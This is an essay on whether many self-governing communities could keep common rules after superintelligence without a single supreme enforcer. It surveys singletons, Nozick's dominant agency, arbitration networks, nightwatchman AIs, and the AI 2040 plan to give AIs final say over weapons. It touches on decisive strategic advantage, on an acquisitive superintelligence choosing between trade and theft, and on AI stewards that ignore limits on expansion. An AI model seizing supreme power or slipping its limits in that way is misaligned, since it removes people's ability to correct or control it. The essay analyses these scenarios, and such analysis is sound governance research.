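# Whether a plural order after superintelligence can be stable without a single enforcing power

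## What a plural order, a federation and a singleton are

Many writers on the far future hope that communities with different values will be able to live side by side, each under its own laws, while all of them keep a few common rules, such as a ban on attacking one another. This raises the question of who would stop a community that set out to conquer the rest.

Within a country, police and courts punish aggressors. Between countries nobody does so reliably, and across space punishment would be even less reliable. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes an aggressor that conquers a galaxy others have already settled. The neighbouring galaxies may need millions of years to find out and prepare a response. Even then, each would rather strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment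 to others.

### The terms, and ten communities around a star

The debate concerns the time after superintelligence, which means AI that far exceeds the best humans in every field of thought. (The definition on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, also covers enhanced biological minds, but the arguments about enforcement mostly concern machines.)

A plural order is an arrangement in which many communities with different values govern themselves side by side, even if they are hostile to one another. A federation is a plural order whose members have also agreed on a short list of common rules, called their compact, and on some way of upholding them. Political theorists often use "federation" more strictly. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on federalism, a federation has a common government and a constitution that divides power between that government and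 the members. Neither side can change this division alone. In a confederation, members can typically leave by law, and the centre holds only the authority they delegate to it. The wider sense used here covers both, which is useful because the dispute is about how much central authority a lasting federation needs.

One example can carry most of the argument. Ten communities of equal strength have settled around one star and accept a compact with three rules:

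- No community may attack another.
- No community may seize territory that the compact assigns to someone else.
- Every resident may leave the community he or she lives in.

One of the ten now considers breaking the compact in secret, say by building weapons inside a moon where the others cannot look. An eleventh community, within easy reach of the ten, never signed the compact, so it breaks no promise whatever it does. It is a non-joiner, which means a community that has not accepted the compact, although it and the federation can reach each other.

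The example is fairly favorable to the hope that the ten can keep order without a single enforcing power, because they start as equals and news crosses a planetary system in hours.

The type of federation depends on how its members uphold their compact. If they give one office the final say on the use of force, they have what the political scientist Vincent Ostrom called a monocentric system in *Polycentricity* (1972). He defined a polycentric system as one in which many officials and bodies hold limited and fairly independent powers to make, enforce and change rules, and none of them has an ultimate monopoly over the legitimate use of force.

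This definition doesn't settle whether a plural order needs a single enforcing power. Aligica and Tarko (2012), in *Polycentricity*, describe the many centres as operating "under an overarching set of rules". An earlier definition by Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren, which Tufts University's *Polycentrism* quotes, lets the centres turn to "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts". Somebody has to uphold these rules and run these mechanisms, and whoever does might turn out to be supreme. Ostrom wrote that laws never enforce themselves and that some decision makers must be able to impose sanctions on others, so every political system contains some inequality of power. In his view, polycentric government is possible only as long as no single set of decision makers dominates all the rest.

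The field evidence for polycentric government doesn't cover cases like the ten communities, which have no state around them. Aligica and Tarko recount studies of police services in American cities, which found that mixtures of small, medium and large departments were generally more efficient than one or two large ones. All those departments worked inside a national state with its own courts and army.

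### What makes something a singleton

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the debate its central term in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), a note published in a journal the following year. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. According to Bostrom, this agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton may leave these powers mostly unused.

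A singleton and a world government can overlap, but each can exist without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as all humankind united under one common political authority. Bostrom treats that as one type of singleton among many, and a sufficiently powerful machine could be another. But he writes that a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilisations were within reach.

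Suppose the ten communities merge into one republic with one army. However firmly the republic rules its own members, it is not a singleton as long as the eleventh community stays independent and within reach. A council of ten delegates with no forces of its own is not a singleton either, because it could not prevent even a threat from inside.

A harder case is a council that looks just as weak, but whose automated security system could stop any member, and the eleventh community too, from doing anything the system forbids. This would be an implicit singleton, an arrangement that its members present as a federation but whose rules hold only because one part of it acts as a supreme enforcer. Much of the later dispute is about how often federations that look plural would be implicit singletons.

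### Lasting, plural and good

An order is stable if it recovers from ordinary shocks and persists because no member or coalition able to overturn it would gain by doing so. Among ten equal members, one attacking alone would face nine defenders, but six together could conquer the other four and divide their land. Each of the six would then go from one territory to one and two-thirds. Whether that gain is worth the fighting depends on military technology. Under defence dominance, where holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, the six would probably leave the four alone.

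A single rule is self-enforcing if each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off, given how the others respond. This is consistent with Ostrom's point that a written law does nothing unless someone can impose sanctions, since here the parties themselves impose them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) uses this logic to model a superintelligence with alien and acquisitive aims that chooses between trading with humans and stealing from them. In the model, it cooperates when humans can credibly punish theft.

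For the member that considers a secret breach, the condition takes one line of algebra. Let G be its gain if nobody finds out, p the chance that the others detect the breach, and L the net loss they then impose. Breaking the rule pays on average only if (1 − p)G is greater than pL, so the member does better to keep the rule whenever

p > G / (G + L).

If the loss is nine times the gain, any chance of detection above one in ten is enough to deter a breach. If the loss only equals the gain, the others must catch the breach more than half the time. If the breach would make the violator too strong to punish, the loss drops to zero and no chance of detection is high enough. The calculation also assumes that the other nine will make the sacrifices needed to respond, which the galaxies in Forethought's scenario would prefer to avoid.

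An order can be stable in this sense without staying plural or being good. Max Ramsahoye (2026) describes several such cases in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, which revisits the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a utopia made up of many different utopias. In one case, a single culture spreads until it has replaced all the others. The result could last for a very long time, but it would not be plural. In another, every community seals its borders against people and ideas, so no resident can leave. That world is plural and may be just as durable, but it is bad for anyone born into a bad community. Ramsahoye also describes a milder version, a stable mixture of good and terrible societies in which neither kind can expand at the other's expense.

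The same distinction applies to the compact's three rules. The bans on attack and seizure keep the ten communities separate and in existence, while the right to leave protects the people inside them. An order that followed the first two rules for a million years but ignored the third would still be stable by the definition above.

A singleton doesn't guarantee any of the three either. Bostrom says a singleton can be good, bad or neutral, and may contain a great variety of independent agents. He says only that it "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it head off every internal challenge. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) disputes even that, arguing that minds and polities always contain divisions and cannot become fully unified. This seems right about human minds and states. It is much less clear whether it also applies to a machine that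 engineers have designed for unity of purpose, and the history of empires can't settle that question.

### What superintelligence changes

Political theorists have argued for centuries about whether many powers can keep peace without a ruler above them. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces the debate from Dante to the present. Dante held that two equal rulers in conflict need a third party with wider jurisdiction over both. Hobbes thought that a world of several sovereign states was bearable. In 1651 he wrote that leagues between states with no common power above them were lawful, and profitable "for the time they last". In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre proposed a permanent congress of European princes whose members would jointly take up arms against any state that broke the treaty. Rousseau found the plan perfectly rational but did not expect the princes to join it. In 1795 Kant called for a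 federation that would secure the freedom of each state without acquiring the powers of a state. He feared that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism, and that its laws would lose their force as its range grew until it collapsed into anarchy.

These authors took for granted some conditions that superintelligence may remove, including that power shifts slowly. Saint-Pierre's congress works only if the other princes together can beat the offender, which was a fair assumption in his Europe. With superintelligence, one party might quickly gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to defeat all the others together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that before either has such a lead, the United States and China should each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of all power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having everything, so they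 have reason to agree to share. Once one of them has won, it no longer has an incentive to honour the deal. Domestic checks on power may also depend on rough equality. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) finds that devices such as independent oversight work today, when differences in capability are limited, and asks whether they would still work if the differences were radical.

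Enforcement has also always depended on officials, who are few, get tired and sometimes refuse. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) notes that these human limits let today's authorities detect and punish only some violations, and that AI agents could for the first time make "perfect enforcement" possible, down to the smallest infraction. This removes part of Kant's worry, since a law that machines apply everywhere need not weaken as its range grows. But it makes the other part worse, as the same article warns that people could lose the ability to resist unjust laws and that whoever controls the enforcing agents would gain unprecedented legal power. Automation might matter even more across interstellar distances, because an enforcer already on the spot doesn't have to wait for news or send a fleet.

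Hobbes could treat leagues as temporary because everything political was, but that could change. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how decision-makers could give an AI the goal of enforcing a particular constitution and the power to do it. It also lists the first immortal beings among the developments that could make present choices last. Rulers would no longer die, and founders' intentions would no longer fade. The physicist Jess Riedel, whose definition appears in *What is lock-in?*, counts values as locked in if a singleton run by such an AI holds them and they do not change over time. A compact among the ten communities might therefore hold for as long as the star burns, whether or not it was drafted well.

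How fast and how far any of this will go is uncertain. But if even a moderate version comes true, the ten communities cannot simply adopt Saint-Pierre's or Kant's answer. They can choose from three answers in the current literature.

- Every stable federation contains a singleton, whether or not its members admit it, because common rules last only where something can overpower anyone who breaks them.
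- The members of a federation can enforce the rules among themselves, by watching one another and jointly resisting or punishing whoever breaks the compact, with no supreme power above them.
- Every settlement should have a nightwatchman built into it from the start, an AI system that enforces a minimal set of prohibitions and does nothing else.

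## Proposals for many communities under a few common rules

Most of these proposals follow a pattern from the third part of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick argued that people differ too much for any one society to be the best home for all of them, so he proposed a framework in which they can start whatever communities they like and leave the ones they dislike. A community may be as strict as it wants, as long as its members stay by choice and it doesn't force its vision on outsiders. The enforcer is a minimal state, which Forethought summarizes as a "nightwatchman state" that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends against outside attack. Nozick thought such a state would arise once one protection firm dominated its rivals.

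The compact of the ten communities is close to Nozick's framework and also includes the right to leave. That right does little for people who have nowhere to go. Ramsahoye points out that existing states own the vast majority of land and restrict who may enter, so people today often cannot move to the society they prefer, and groups have almost no room to found a new one. Settling space would end the shortage of land, but communities could still refuse to admit newcomers.

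In Scott Alexander's Archipelago, a thought experiment he published on his blog in 2014, each group lives on its own island under its own laws. A central body called UniGov keeps the islands from attacking one another and guarantees that every resident can leave, including those born there. To do this, UniGov has to be stronger than any one island, and probably stronger than several together.

### Members that check one another

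Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller want common rules without a ruler. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the AI chapter of their book *Gaming the Future*, describes civilisation as a network of entities that make requests of one another. These units can be people, firms, governments or AI systems rather than territories, and the main common rule is that they deal with each other voluntarily. They leave an arrangement by no longer taking part in it.

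One of their models is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which lets specialised programs cooperate under a few simple rules. Another is the United States Constitution, which gave each official only the power the job required and set institutions against each other. The three writers count the resulting slowness as a benefit, because a slow government is less dangerous than a tyrannical one.

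No single agent enforces the rule. Each entity faces the joint resistance of all the others, and the book proposes two protections to make this resistance effective. The first is an "active shield" against physical attack, made up of watchers who also watch one another. The second is computer security that would withstand hacking however intelligent the attacker is. Small players have a reason to uphold this system because it lets them benefit from everyone else's work.

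This reason no longer holds if one entity grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger than it is. Foresight Institute states this condition for single entities, but a coalition can also be that large, like the six communities that could conquer the other four.

The chapter also argues against trying to build a singleton. If a nuclear power believes that a rival will soon have an AI able to take over the world, it has an interest in striking first, so the attempt is dangerous even if such an AI is impossible. This is a good argument about the transition, but it doesn't show that an order with many powers would last afterwards. Duettmann, Peterson and Miller aim only to preserve such an order until later intelligences can improve on it.

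Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, applies a similar idea to AI systems in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, a talk at the AI company DeepMind. Tang proposes AI stewards modelled on the kami of Japanese Shinto, in which a kami may be the spirit of one river or one old tree. Each steward would serve a single place, practice or network of people, and one that looked after a river would not seek to manage the forest.

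Because Tang does not expect the stewards to stay small on their own, engineers would give each one a resource cap and an expiry date, the stewards would enter pacts not to expand, and any wider mandate would need fresh democratic approval. Readers of the talk dispute whether such limits would survive competition. Under the principle of federation, stewards would agree on shared rules for dealing with each other peacefully. Under subsidiarity, the smallest unit that can solve a problem would do so, and a national system would step in only where a city's system could not cope. People would keep the right to contest, audit and leave, and because everyone would belong to several overlapping communities, no one steward would control a person's whole life.

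Tang's evidence comes from Taiwan. In one case the organisers sent text messages to 200,000 people about fraudulent investment advertisements that used faked videos of celebrities. They then invited 447 citizens to deliberate at 44 online tables. The resulting package had more than 85 per cent support across parties, and the legal changes passed within months. This is fairly impressive evidence that a divided public can agree on common rules quickly. But a state could enforce these rules once they became law, and a federation of stewards would have no comparable power.

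### Open borders and lasting cultures

Ramsahoye focuses more on culture than on weapons, and compares possible worlds on two variables. The first, cultural integrity, is how well a community preserves its way of life as newcomers arrive and generations pass. The second, permeability, is how easily people and ideas cross its borders.

- If both are high, communities remain distinct while people move freely between them. This is the meta-utopia that Ramsahoye hopes for.
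- If integrity is high and permeability low, the result is the earlier case of sealed enclosures.
- If integrity is low and permeability high, the result can be the earlier case of a single surviving culture.
- If both are low, communities lose their identity, and closed borders keep out any influence that might revive them.

The two variables work against each other. A community can resist a spreading culture by filtering information and closing its borders, but the same measures trap its residents and cut them off from moral ideas they might have learned from. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote this part of the article, calls this the symmetry problem. He notes that a central authority like UniGov could impose such controls, but communities could also adopt them one by one under competitive pressure. So a central enforcer does not solve the problem and might make it worse. Aggarwal says it is an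 open empirical question whether defences can be selective enough to stop a takeover without stopping everything else.

Ramsahoye's diagram puts Duettmann's "multi-polar active shields" in the same corner as the sealed enclosures. This seems unfair, because the shield in *Gaming the Future* is meant to stop physical attacks, and the book advocates as much trade and cooperation across borders as possible.

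Ramsahoye proposes a democratic world federation of cultures. Individuals could move between communities, and dissatisfied groups could found new ones, for which charter cities are the closest existing mechanism. Each culture would have an AI representative in a kind of parliament. The federation would have to restrain cultures that try to expand. Ramsahoye wants the federation to rest on voluntary cooperation, but permits non-violent intervention against a regime that uses the principle of non-interference to lock its people in.

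Ramsahoye also says that a good design must make upholding the structure the best strategy for each member. This is close to the definition of a self-enforcing rule, but the article gives no argument that its own design meets the condition. The one institution it recommends, an online platform called the Internet Government, is still an early concept. The platform would help cultures debate and compromise but could not stop an attack.

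### A waypoint and a treaty for space

In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (January 2026), the philosopher William MacAskill describes viatopia, which is less specific than any of these designs. A society in viatopia is well placed to get close to its best possible future, even if nobody knows yet what that future looks like. MacAskill compares it to lost adventurers who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground.

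MacAskill contrasts this with two familiar attitudes. Utopians pick an ideal end state and aim for it. Others solve the most urgent problems one at a time, an approach Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. He thinks the second attitude is wiser but gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive at once.

MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes the ability to avoid war, very low catastrophic risk, open options, debate in which better arguments win out over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements. Ramsahoye quotes another of MacAskill's aims, a society "where many different moral points of view can flourish".

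A viatopia has no fixed members or rules of exit, so none of this amounts to a constitution. Under the formal definition, a society qualifies if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A society with a 50 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 50 per cent chance of a worthless one would just pass, and a well-run singleton could pass too. MacAskill mentions Nozick's framework and Archipelago as proposals for what a viatopia might look like, along with the "long reflection", a safe and stable period in which humanity works out what to aim for.

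He also doesn't want the mix of communities to stay fixed. In his version, people choose freely where to live and the best societies win out over time. Ramsahoye agrees, and counts permanent variety without such selection as a moral catastrophe, though a lesser one. Both therefore want the common rules to last while the communities change.

The most concrete plan is in *AI 2040* (July 2026), a scenario that the AI Futures Project presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 rather than 2030.

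Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, describes how the scenario ends in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Around 2040, once people are very certain that their AI systems are aligned, they hand over what he calls the sovereignty layer of government, giving the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Human leaders continue to make everyday policy. If a president attempted a coup and ordered a launch, the AI in control of the missiles would refuse. Alexander doesn't say whether this would be one system or several that bargain with each other. A single system with this power would probably be what Bostrom calls a singleton.

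The plan for space is in an epilogue and a supplement. According to Alexander, the team kept it out of the main text because a discussion of which type of auction should allocate galaxies might put off officials in Washington. The central common rule is respect for property. The supplement, as quoted by Forethought, suggests that every probe sent to settle a star system might have to carry a nightwatchman AI, which would prevent the colony from seizing others' resources. Forethought says the supplement also discusses market and democratic methods for deciding which other acts to prohibit. Forethought's account does not mention a right for residents to leave a colony.

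*Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, a critic's post on the forum LessWrong, adds that claims to space resources would be distributed broadly, along with a set of Universal Rights, and that holders could sell their claims. The units would thus be owners as much as communities. The critic likes the rights but objects to the sales. When Russia privatised its state companies, ordinary citizens received shares and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people had control. Losing galaxies this way could be far worse, because how long people can live may depend on the resources they own. The critic would forbid the sale of these claims, or leave most of space unallocated so that later generations can correct mistakes.

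### Why plurality is worth having

Advocates give several reasons for wanting many communities at all, and they don't all support the same kind of order.

MacAskill's main reason is moral uncertainty. Thinkers since Plato have confidently described perfect societies, many of which look dystopian to us. If our descendants are likely to judge our ideals the same way, it would be foolish to impose one of them on the whole future. This supports preserving many views while people are still learning, but it gives less guidance on what to do if they ever stop.

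Another reason is trade. Someone who cares only about life in the Milky Way and someone who cares about distant galaxies can both get nearly everything they want if they agree to divide space accordingly. This gain exists only because their values differ, and it depends on both sides keeping the agreement.

Plurality also makes it less likely that a bad ruler will control everyone. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that even a democratic country could well become autocratic once neither its economy nor its army needs human labour, so no single country should become dominant. Suppose each of the ten communities has a 20 per cent chance of falling under a tyrant, independently of the others. On average two will fall, so the expected share of people under tyranny is the same as if one government with a 20 per cent risk ruled everyone. But the chance that all ten fall is only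 about one in ten million. Independence is doubtful, though, because the cause that Forethought names would affect every community with advanced AI at the same time.

The last reason for a plural order is self-determination, which would matter even if one government could run everyone's life better. It also has the widest appeal. Ramsahoye thinks that right-libertarians and defenders of cultural diversity could both accept a plural order for this reason. Even a movement that would prefer to convert everyone might settle for a secure region of its own if its rivals were too strong. But it is unclear whether the right to decide belongs to the community or the individual. For example, a community that votes to close its borders exercises self-determination but denies it to any resident who wants to leave.

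### How many holders of power

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* tries to estimate how much plurality would be best. It puts the best number of powerholders, the people who collectively shape the future, at about ten thousand to one million.

Its first model has three types of people. Bodhisattvas want to fill the universe with many kinds of flourishing beings. Rivals want the same resources for something incompatible, such as keeping space untouched. Easygoers, who are much more common, care about a good life in the Milky Way and very little about anything further out. When space is auctioned, easygoers bid up the price of nearby galaxies, while bodhisattvas and rivals split the cheap distant ones. With B bodhisattvas and R rivals, the future achieves B / (B + R) of its possible value.

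If each of N powerholders has a chance p of being a bodhisattva and q of being a rival, the average share works out to

p / (p + q) × [1 − (1 − p − q)^N].

The part in square brackets is the chance that the group includes at least one bodhisattva or rival. In Forethought's example, p and q are both one in 10,000. Ten powerholders achieve about 0.1 per cent of the possible value on average, a thousand achieve 9 per cent, and ten thousand achieve 43 per cent. By 100,000 the average has levelled off at 50 per cent, and adding more people only makes the result less variable. The true rates are very uncertain. Forethought's guesses for p run from one in four to one in a million, which is why it expects gains to continue up to about 10^5 or 10^6 powerholders.

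The second model concerns goods that everyone values a little, but less than their own private projects. Let m be the value of a unit spent on the shared good relative to a unit spent on one's own project. If N people each move one unit to the shared good, each gives up 1 and gains m × N, so the deal is worthwhile when N is at least 1/m. Forethought guesses that m lies between 1 and one-millionth, so this model also implies gains from adding powerholders, up to about a million.

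Powerholders might also think better about their values if there were more of them. A dictator surrounded by flatterers has nobody to argue with, and going from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred would fix most of that. Larger numbers make it more likely that somebody argues for a rare but important moral view. Forethought expects this benefit to stop growing at around 10^4 powerholders, since at least one of them would probably have told their AIs to explore every value system.

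In the models, the main drawback of having more powerholders is that a larger group is more likely to include a destroyer, someone who would ruin everything if able to. Forethought's wild guess is that between one in 10^4 and one in 10^8 people are destroyers. When it adds them to the first model, increasing the number of powerholders helps only up to about 10^4. Forethought gives this result less weight than the others because it thinks one actor probably couldn't destroy that much.

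The exact range deserves little trust, and Forethought calls it very sensitive to guesses. The models assume that any two powerholders differ as much as two random people alive today. This is least plausible for small groups, since members of a coup tend to come from the same background. The models also assume that, under the correct morality, value rises linearly with resources, and they leave out the unfairness and illegitimacy of concentrated power. Given these limitations, Forethought's best guess is that the overall optimum is higher than 10^4 to 10^6.

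The range permits a surprising amount of concentration. If eight billion people each received a claim to space and only one in 100,000 kept it, about 80,000 owners would remain, well within the range. The LessWrong critic would still object, with good reason, because the remaining owners would mostly be people who were already rich rather than a random sample of humanity.

A bigger limitation on the question of enforcement is that the models assume a working order already exists. The auction needs someone to protect the winners' property, and the deals over shared goods need people to pay what they promised. Forethought expects the other powerholders to demand verifiable commitments from a potential destroyer before letting it leave the solar system. That would be enforcement by the members, and the models don't show that it would work.

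### Who enforces each design

| Design | Units | Main common rules | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's framework | Voluntary communities | No imposing a vision on others; freedom to leave | A minimal state |
| Archipelago | Islands with their own laws | No attacks; freedom to leave | UniGov |
| *Gaming the Future* | People, institutions and AIs | Voluntary dealings only | All the other entities jointly |
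| Tang's kami | Local AI stewards and the people they serve | Limits on scope; peaceful dealings; local decisions first | Unnamed, but not a larger AI |
| Ramsahoye's meta-utopia | Cultures | Free exit and entry; no cultural takeover | Unnamed |
| Viatopia | Not specified | None fixed | Unnamed |
| *AI 2040* | States on Earth; owners and colonies in space | Property rights; Universal Rights | AIs with the final say over weapons; possibly a nightwatchman AI on each probe |

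The omission matters least for viatopia, which describes a good position to be in and could be combined with any of the enforcers above. It matters more for the kami, because a pact against expansion doesn't stop a steward that ignores it, and Tang doesn't say who would then switch the steward off. Ramsahoye writes of a "global governance response" to regimes that trap their residents, but doesn't say which body would carry it out or what that body could do if the regime refused.

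## The case that every stable federation contains a singleton

Someone who doubts that a federation can do without a supreme enforcer can argue from three premises:

1. Common rules last only if something can enforce them against the strongest possible violator.
2. Whatever can reliably defeat that violator is supreme.
3. Whatever is supreme and acts on one set of rules is a singleton.

If all three premises are true, either the ten communities' compact will eventually fail or something among them is already a singleton, whether or not they have noticed. Each premise sounds plausible on its own, but whether they fit together depends on what "something" and "supreme" mean.

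### Rules and force

Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words", which is the classic statement of the idea behind premise 1. He thought that justice and mercy go against natural passions such as partiality, pride and revenge, so people keep agreements only if they fear a power that would punish them for not doing so. He also observed that cities and kingdoms enlarge their dominions because they fear invasion. One of the ten communities might therefore seize a neighbour's territory even if it only wants to be safe.

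The strongest possible violator may be much more dangerous than the strongest member. Hobbes wrote that even the weakest man can kill the strongest, either by "secret machination" or by joining others who face the same danger. The community that builds weapons inside a moon relies on secrecy, and the six communities that could conquer the other four rely on numbers. An enforcer that can stop only a single member acting openly is therefore not enough.

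But premise 1 is too strong if it requires a force that could defeat every possible coalition. If the ten members are equally powerful, nine could always overpower the tenth, and nothing inside the federation could stop them. The order can still be stable without such a force. Under defence dominance, for example, a coalition of six would lose more than it gained from conquest, so nobody has to stop it.

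A defender of the premise can answer that incentives will shift over millions of years, and that only an unbeatable enforcer is safe against every such shift. This is a reasonable argument for wanting such an enforcer, but it doesn't show that no order can last without one.

### From enforcement to supremacy

Suppose the first of ten communities attacks the second. The other nine respond, and the attacker loses. If the second community attacks instead, a different group of nine responds, which includes the first. So some group can defeat each lone violator, but it doesn't follow that a single power can defeat every violator, just as every child in a school has a mother but they don't all have the same one. The ten communities can form ten different groups of nine, and none of these groups is permanently supreme.

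The natural reply is that these groups overlap so much that they are one body, consisting of the members acting together, which applies the same rules to every offender. Premise 3 would then make that body a singleton. But a singleton in Bostrom's sense must also control things like taxation and territory.

The automated security system that could stop any member would probably qualify as a singleton. It would already guard the territorial map, and nobody could prevent it from levying taxes. The nine communities that unite against an attacker are a much weaker candidate. They share three rules and may disagree about everything else, so they would probably never agree on a tax.

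### Nozick's dominant agency

Nozick described how competing enforcers could turn into one without anyone planning it. Part I of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* begins in a state of nature, where people have rights but no government. They judge their own cases, overestimate the harm done to them and punish too harshly, which leads to feuds. Some are too weak to punish anyone.

So people form mutual-protection associations, in which every member answers every other member's call. Answering every call is tiring, and it lets quarrelsome or paranoid members drag everyone into their disputes. The arrangement also fails when two members call for help against each other. An association that stayed out of such disputes would probably split into warring subgroups, so the surviving associations adopt some procedure for finding out who is right. They also hire specialists, and soon firms are selling protection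 at different prices.

Then clients of different firms come into conflict, and the firms disagree about who is in the right. Nozick considers three outcomes:

- One firm always wins the resulting battles. The loser's clients are badly protected, so they switch to the winner.
- Each firm wins close to its own centre of power. Clients move or switch firms until each firm has its own territory, with a border about as peaceful as one between states.
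- The firms are evenly matched and get tired of fighting, or see in advance that they would. They agree on a court to settle their disputes and become parts of "one unified federal judicial system".

Nozick thinks protection differs from other goods because its value depends on how strong other people's protection is. Unlike a second-best car, which still drives, second-best protection is worth little against a neighbour who has bought the best. As more people buy from the strongest firm, the other firms' protection loses value and their clients leave faster.

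The dominant firm doesn't have to claim any special right. It grants that everyone may defend themselves against unreliable or unfair procedures of justice. But that right includes stopping others from exercising it wrongly, and only the strongest firm can stop everybody. Nozick calls the result a de facto monopoly, because only that firm can act on its own judgment regardless of what others think. (A further step in his argument, about people who refuse to join any firm, turns the monopoly into a minimal state.) The monopoly is close to an implicit singleton, since the firm's supremacy comes from its strength and isn't written into any constitution.

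However, Nozick's argument supports the thesis less than it seems to, because only the case where one firm always wins produces a single dominant power. He concludes that anarchy leads to something like a minimal state "or a group of geographically distinct minimal states". The ten communities already live in separate territories, so they resemble the firms that each win near home. If they set up a common court, they resemble the evenly matched firms, whose federal system of courts has no dominant firm.

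His mechanism would apply to them more directly if a superintelligence could fight on the far side of the planetary system as easily as at home. No community would then have a home advantage, and the weaker ones might turn to the strongest for protection.

### Could the agencies stay separate?

Some anarchists who defend private protection agencies reply that the agencies would settle their disputes by arbitration and remain independent competitors. The economist Tyler Cowen objected that arbitration itself leads back to government. *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy* (Cowen and Sutter 2005) develops the objection with a simple game.

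When the clients of two agencies are in dispute, each agency can challenge or back down. Each does best if it challenges and the other backs down, and worst if both challenge. If neither agency chooses at random, the game has two equilibria, and in each of them one agency challenges and the other backs down. Both outcomes are peaceful, but nothing in the game ensures that the agency whose client is in the right prevails. An agency that repeatedly backs down will also lose its customers, so the market becomes more concentrated.

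An arbitrator can improve on this by deciding each case on the evidence. But then the agencies need a network with procedures for choosing members, arbitrators and rules, and for expelling those who ignore a ruling. Cowen and Sutter point out that the network can also use these procedures to keep out competitors and coerce its own members. It can refuse to arbitrate with a new agency, which then has to fight every dispute or give in. If a two-thirds vote is enough for expulsion, the majority can force a minority to change its laws. In their example, a network of agencies that prohibit drugs threatens to expel the one agency that permits them.

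They call this the paradox of cooperation, because a group organised well enough to keep the peace can also coerce. For example, seven of the ten communities could tell an eighth to change its family law or lose the compact's protection, even though none of the three rules concerns family law.

Merchant guilds arose to protect travelling merchants from princes who took their property, and often later kept out new competitors. In American college sport, the National Collegiate Athletic Association began in the early 1900s to limit violence in football. It later restricted what student athletes could earn, and in 1952 it approved measures to punish members that paid their players.

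Bryan Caplan had already replied to Cowen's original version in *Outline of a Critique of Tyler Cowen's "Law as a Public Good"* (1993). He argues that people boycott a violent agency out of self-interest, because dealing with it might get them killed, whereas each agency that boycotts a peaceful newcomer gives up profitable business for the benefit of the whole industry. So a network might be able to keep order without being able to collude. Caplan and Stringham likewise argue in *Networks, Law, and the Paradox of Cooperation* (2003) that Cowen fails to distinguish cooperation that enforces itself from cooperation that doesn't.

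Caplan adds that some networks can demand more of their members than others. A card network can make painful demands because a bank can't run a credit card alone, while a professional association can't demand much from an economist with tenure. He expects protection agencies to form weak networks, because most crime is local, disputes are fairly rare and each one is different, and the agencies do a lot of other work that needs no network.

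Cowen and Sutter concede that collusion takes more organisation than arbitration, and they call part of their story speculative. Whether they or Caplan are right about the ten communities seems to depend on defence. The communities are probably self-sufficient and rarely deal with each other, which makes them a weak network by Caplan's criteria. But a community expelled from the compact would face nine neighbours who no longer owe it peace. Caplan is right if it can hold out alone, because the threat of expulsion then means little. Otherwise the majority can dictate almost anything, and Cowen and Sutter are right.

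### Problems that a singleton could solve

Bostrom's argument concerns what a world of many powers might fail to do even if it avoided open war. All singletons, he writes, share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Bostrom lists four that may be unsolvable for a large number of independent agencies at the top level:

- arms races, which are costly even if they never lead to war and could end in extinction if they do
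- a race to colonise space that burns up resources everyone could have shared, as the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts for a world without a singleton
- extreme inequality, for example if one state or individual gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to take what others have
- evolutionary pressures that lead somewhere terrible, which a singleton could counter by changing which traits help agents survive and spread

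The compact of the ten communities only partly addresses Bostrom's problems. It forbids attacking others and seizing assigned territory, but allows communities to arm and to race for unassigned territory. It doesn't mention evolutionary pressure. To solve these problems, the ten would need more rules, some of them much harder to monitor than a ban on invasion.

This is a good argument that a federation may need more common authority than its founders expect. But it supports the thesis only indirectly, because a federation that wastes half the resources around it in a colonisation race may still be stable, and independent powers could in principle solve one of these problems by treaty.

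Bostrom also thinks it more likely than not that Earth-originating life will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international organisations. He expects technologies such as better surveillance and lie detection to help a singleton form, but notes that cryptography might hinder one that relies on strong central control. The trend is weaker evidence than it looks, because international organisations have much less power over their members than nation states have over their citizens.

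### The Minds of the Culture

Iain M. Banks set several novels in the Culture, a rich spacefaring civilisation where superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and look after the humans on board. No emperor or central computer rules the Minds, so the Culture looks like a successful plural order.

An AI safety researcher who writes as plex disagreed with this reading in an October 2025 call with Audrey Tang (transcript on SayIt). In plex's view, the Culture is "a kind of singleton" because its Minds have merged values or something like a value handshake, a deal in which agents with different goals adopt a common compromise. If one Mind started doing something repulsive, the others would unite and stop it. Without a unified system for punishing defectors, plex expects Minds that neglect their humans to gradually win out.

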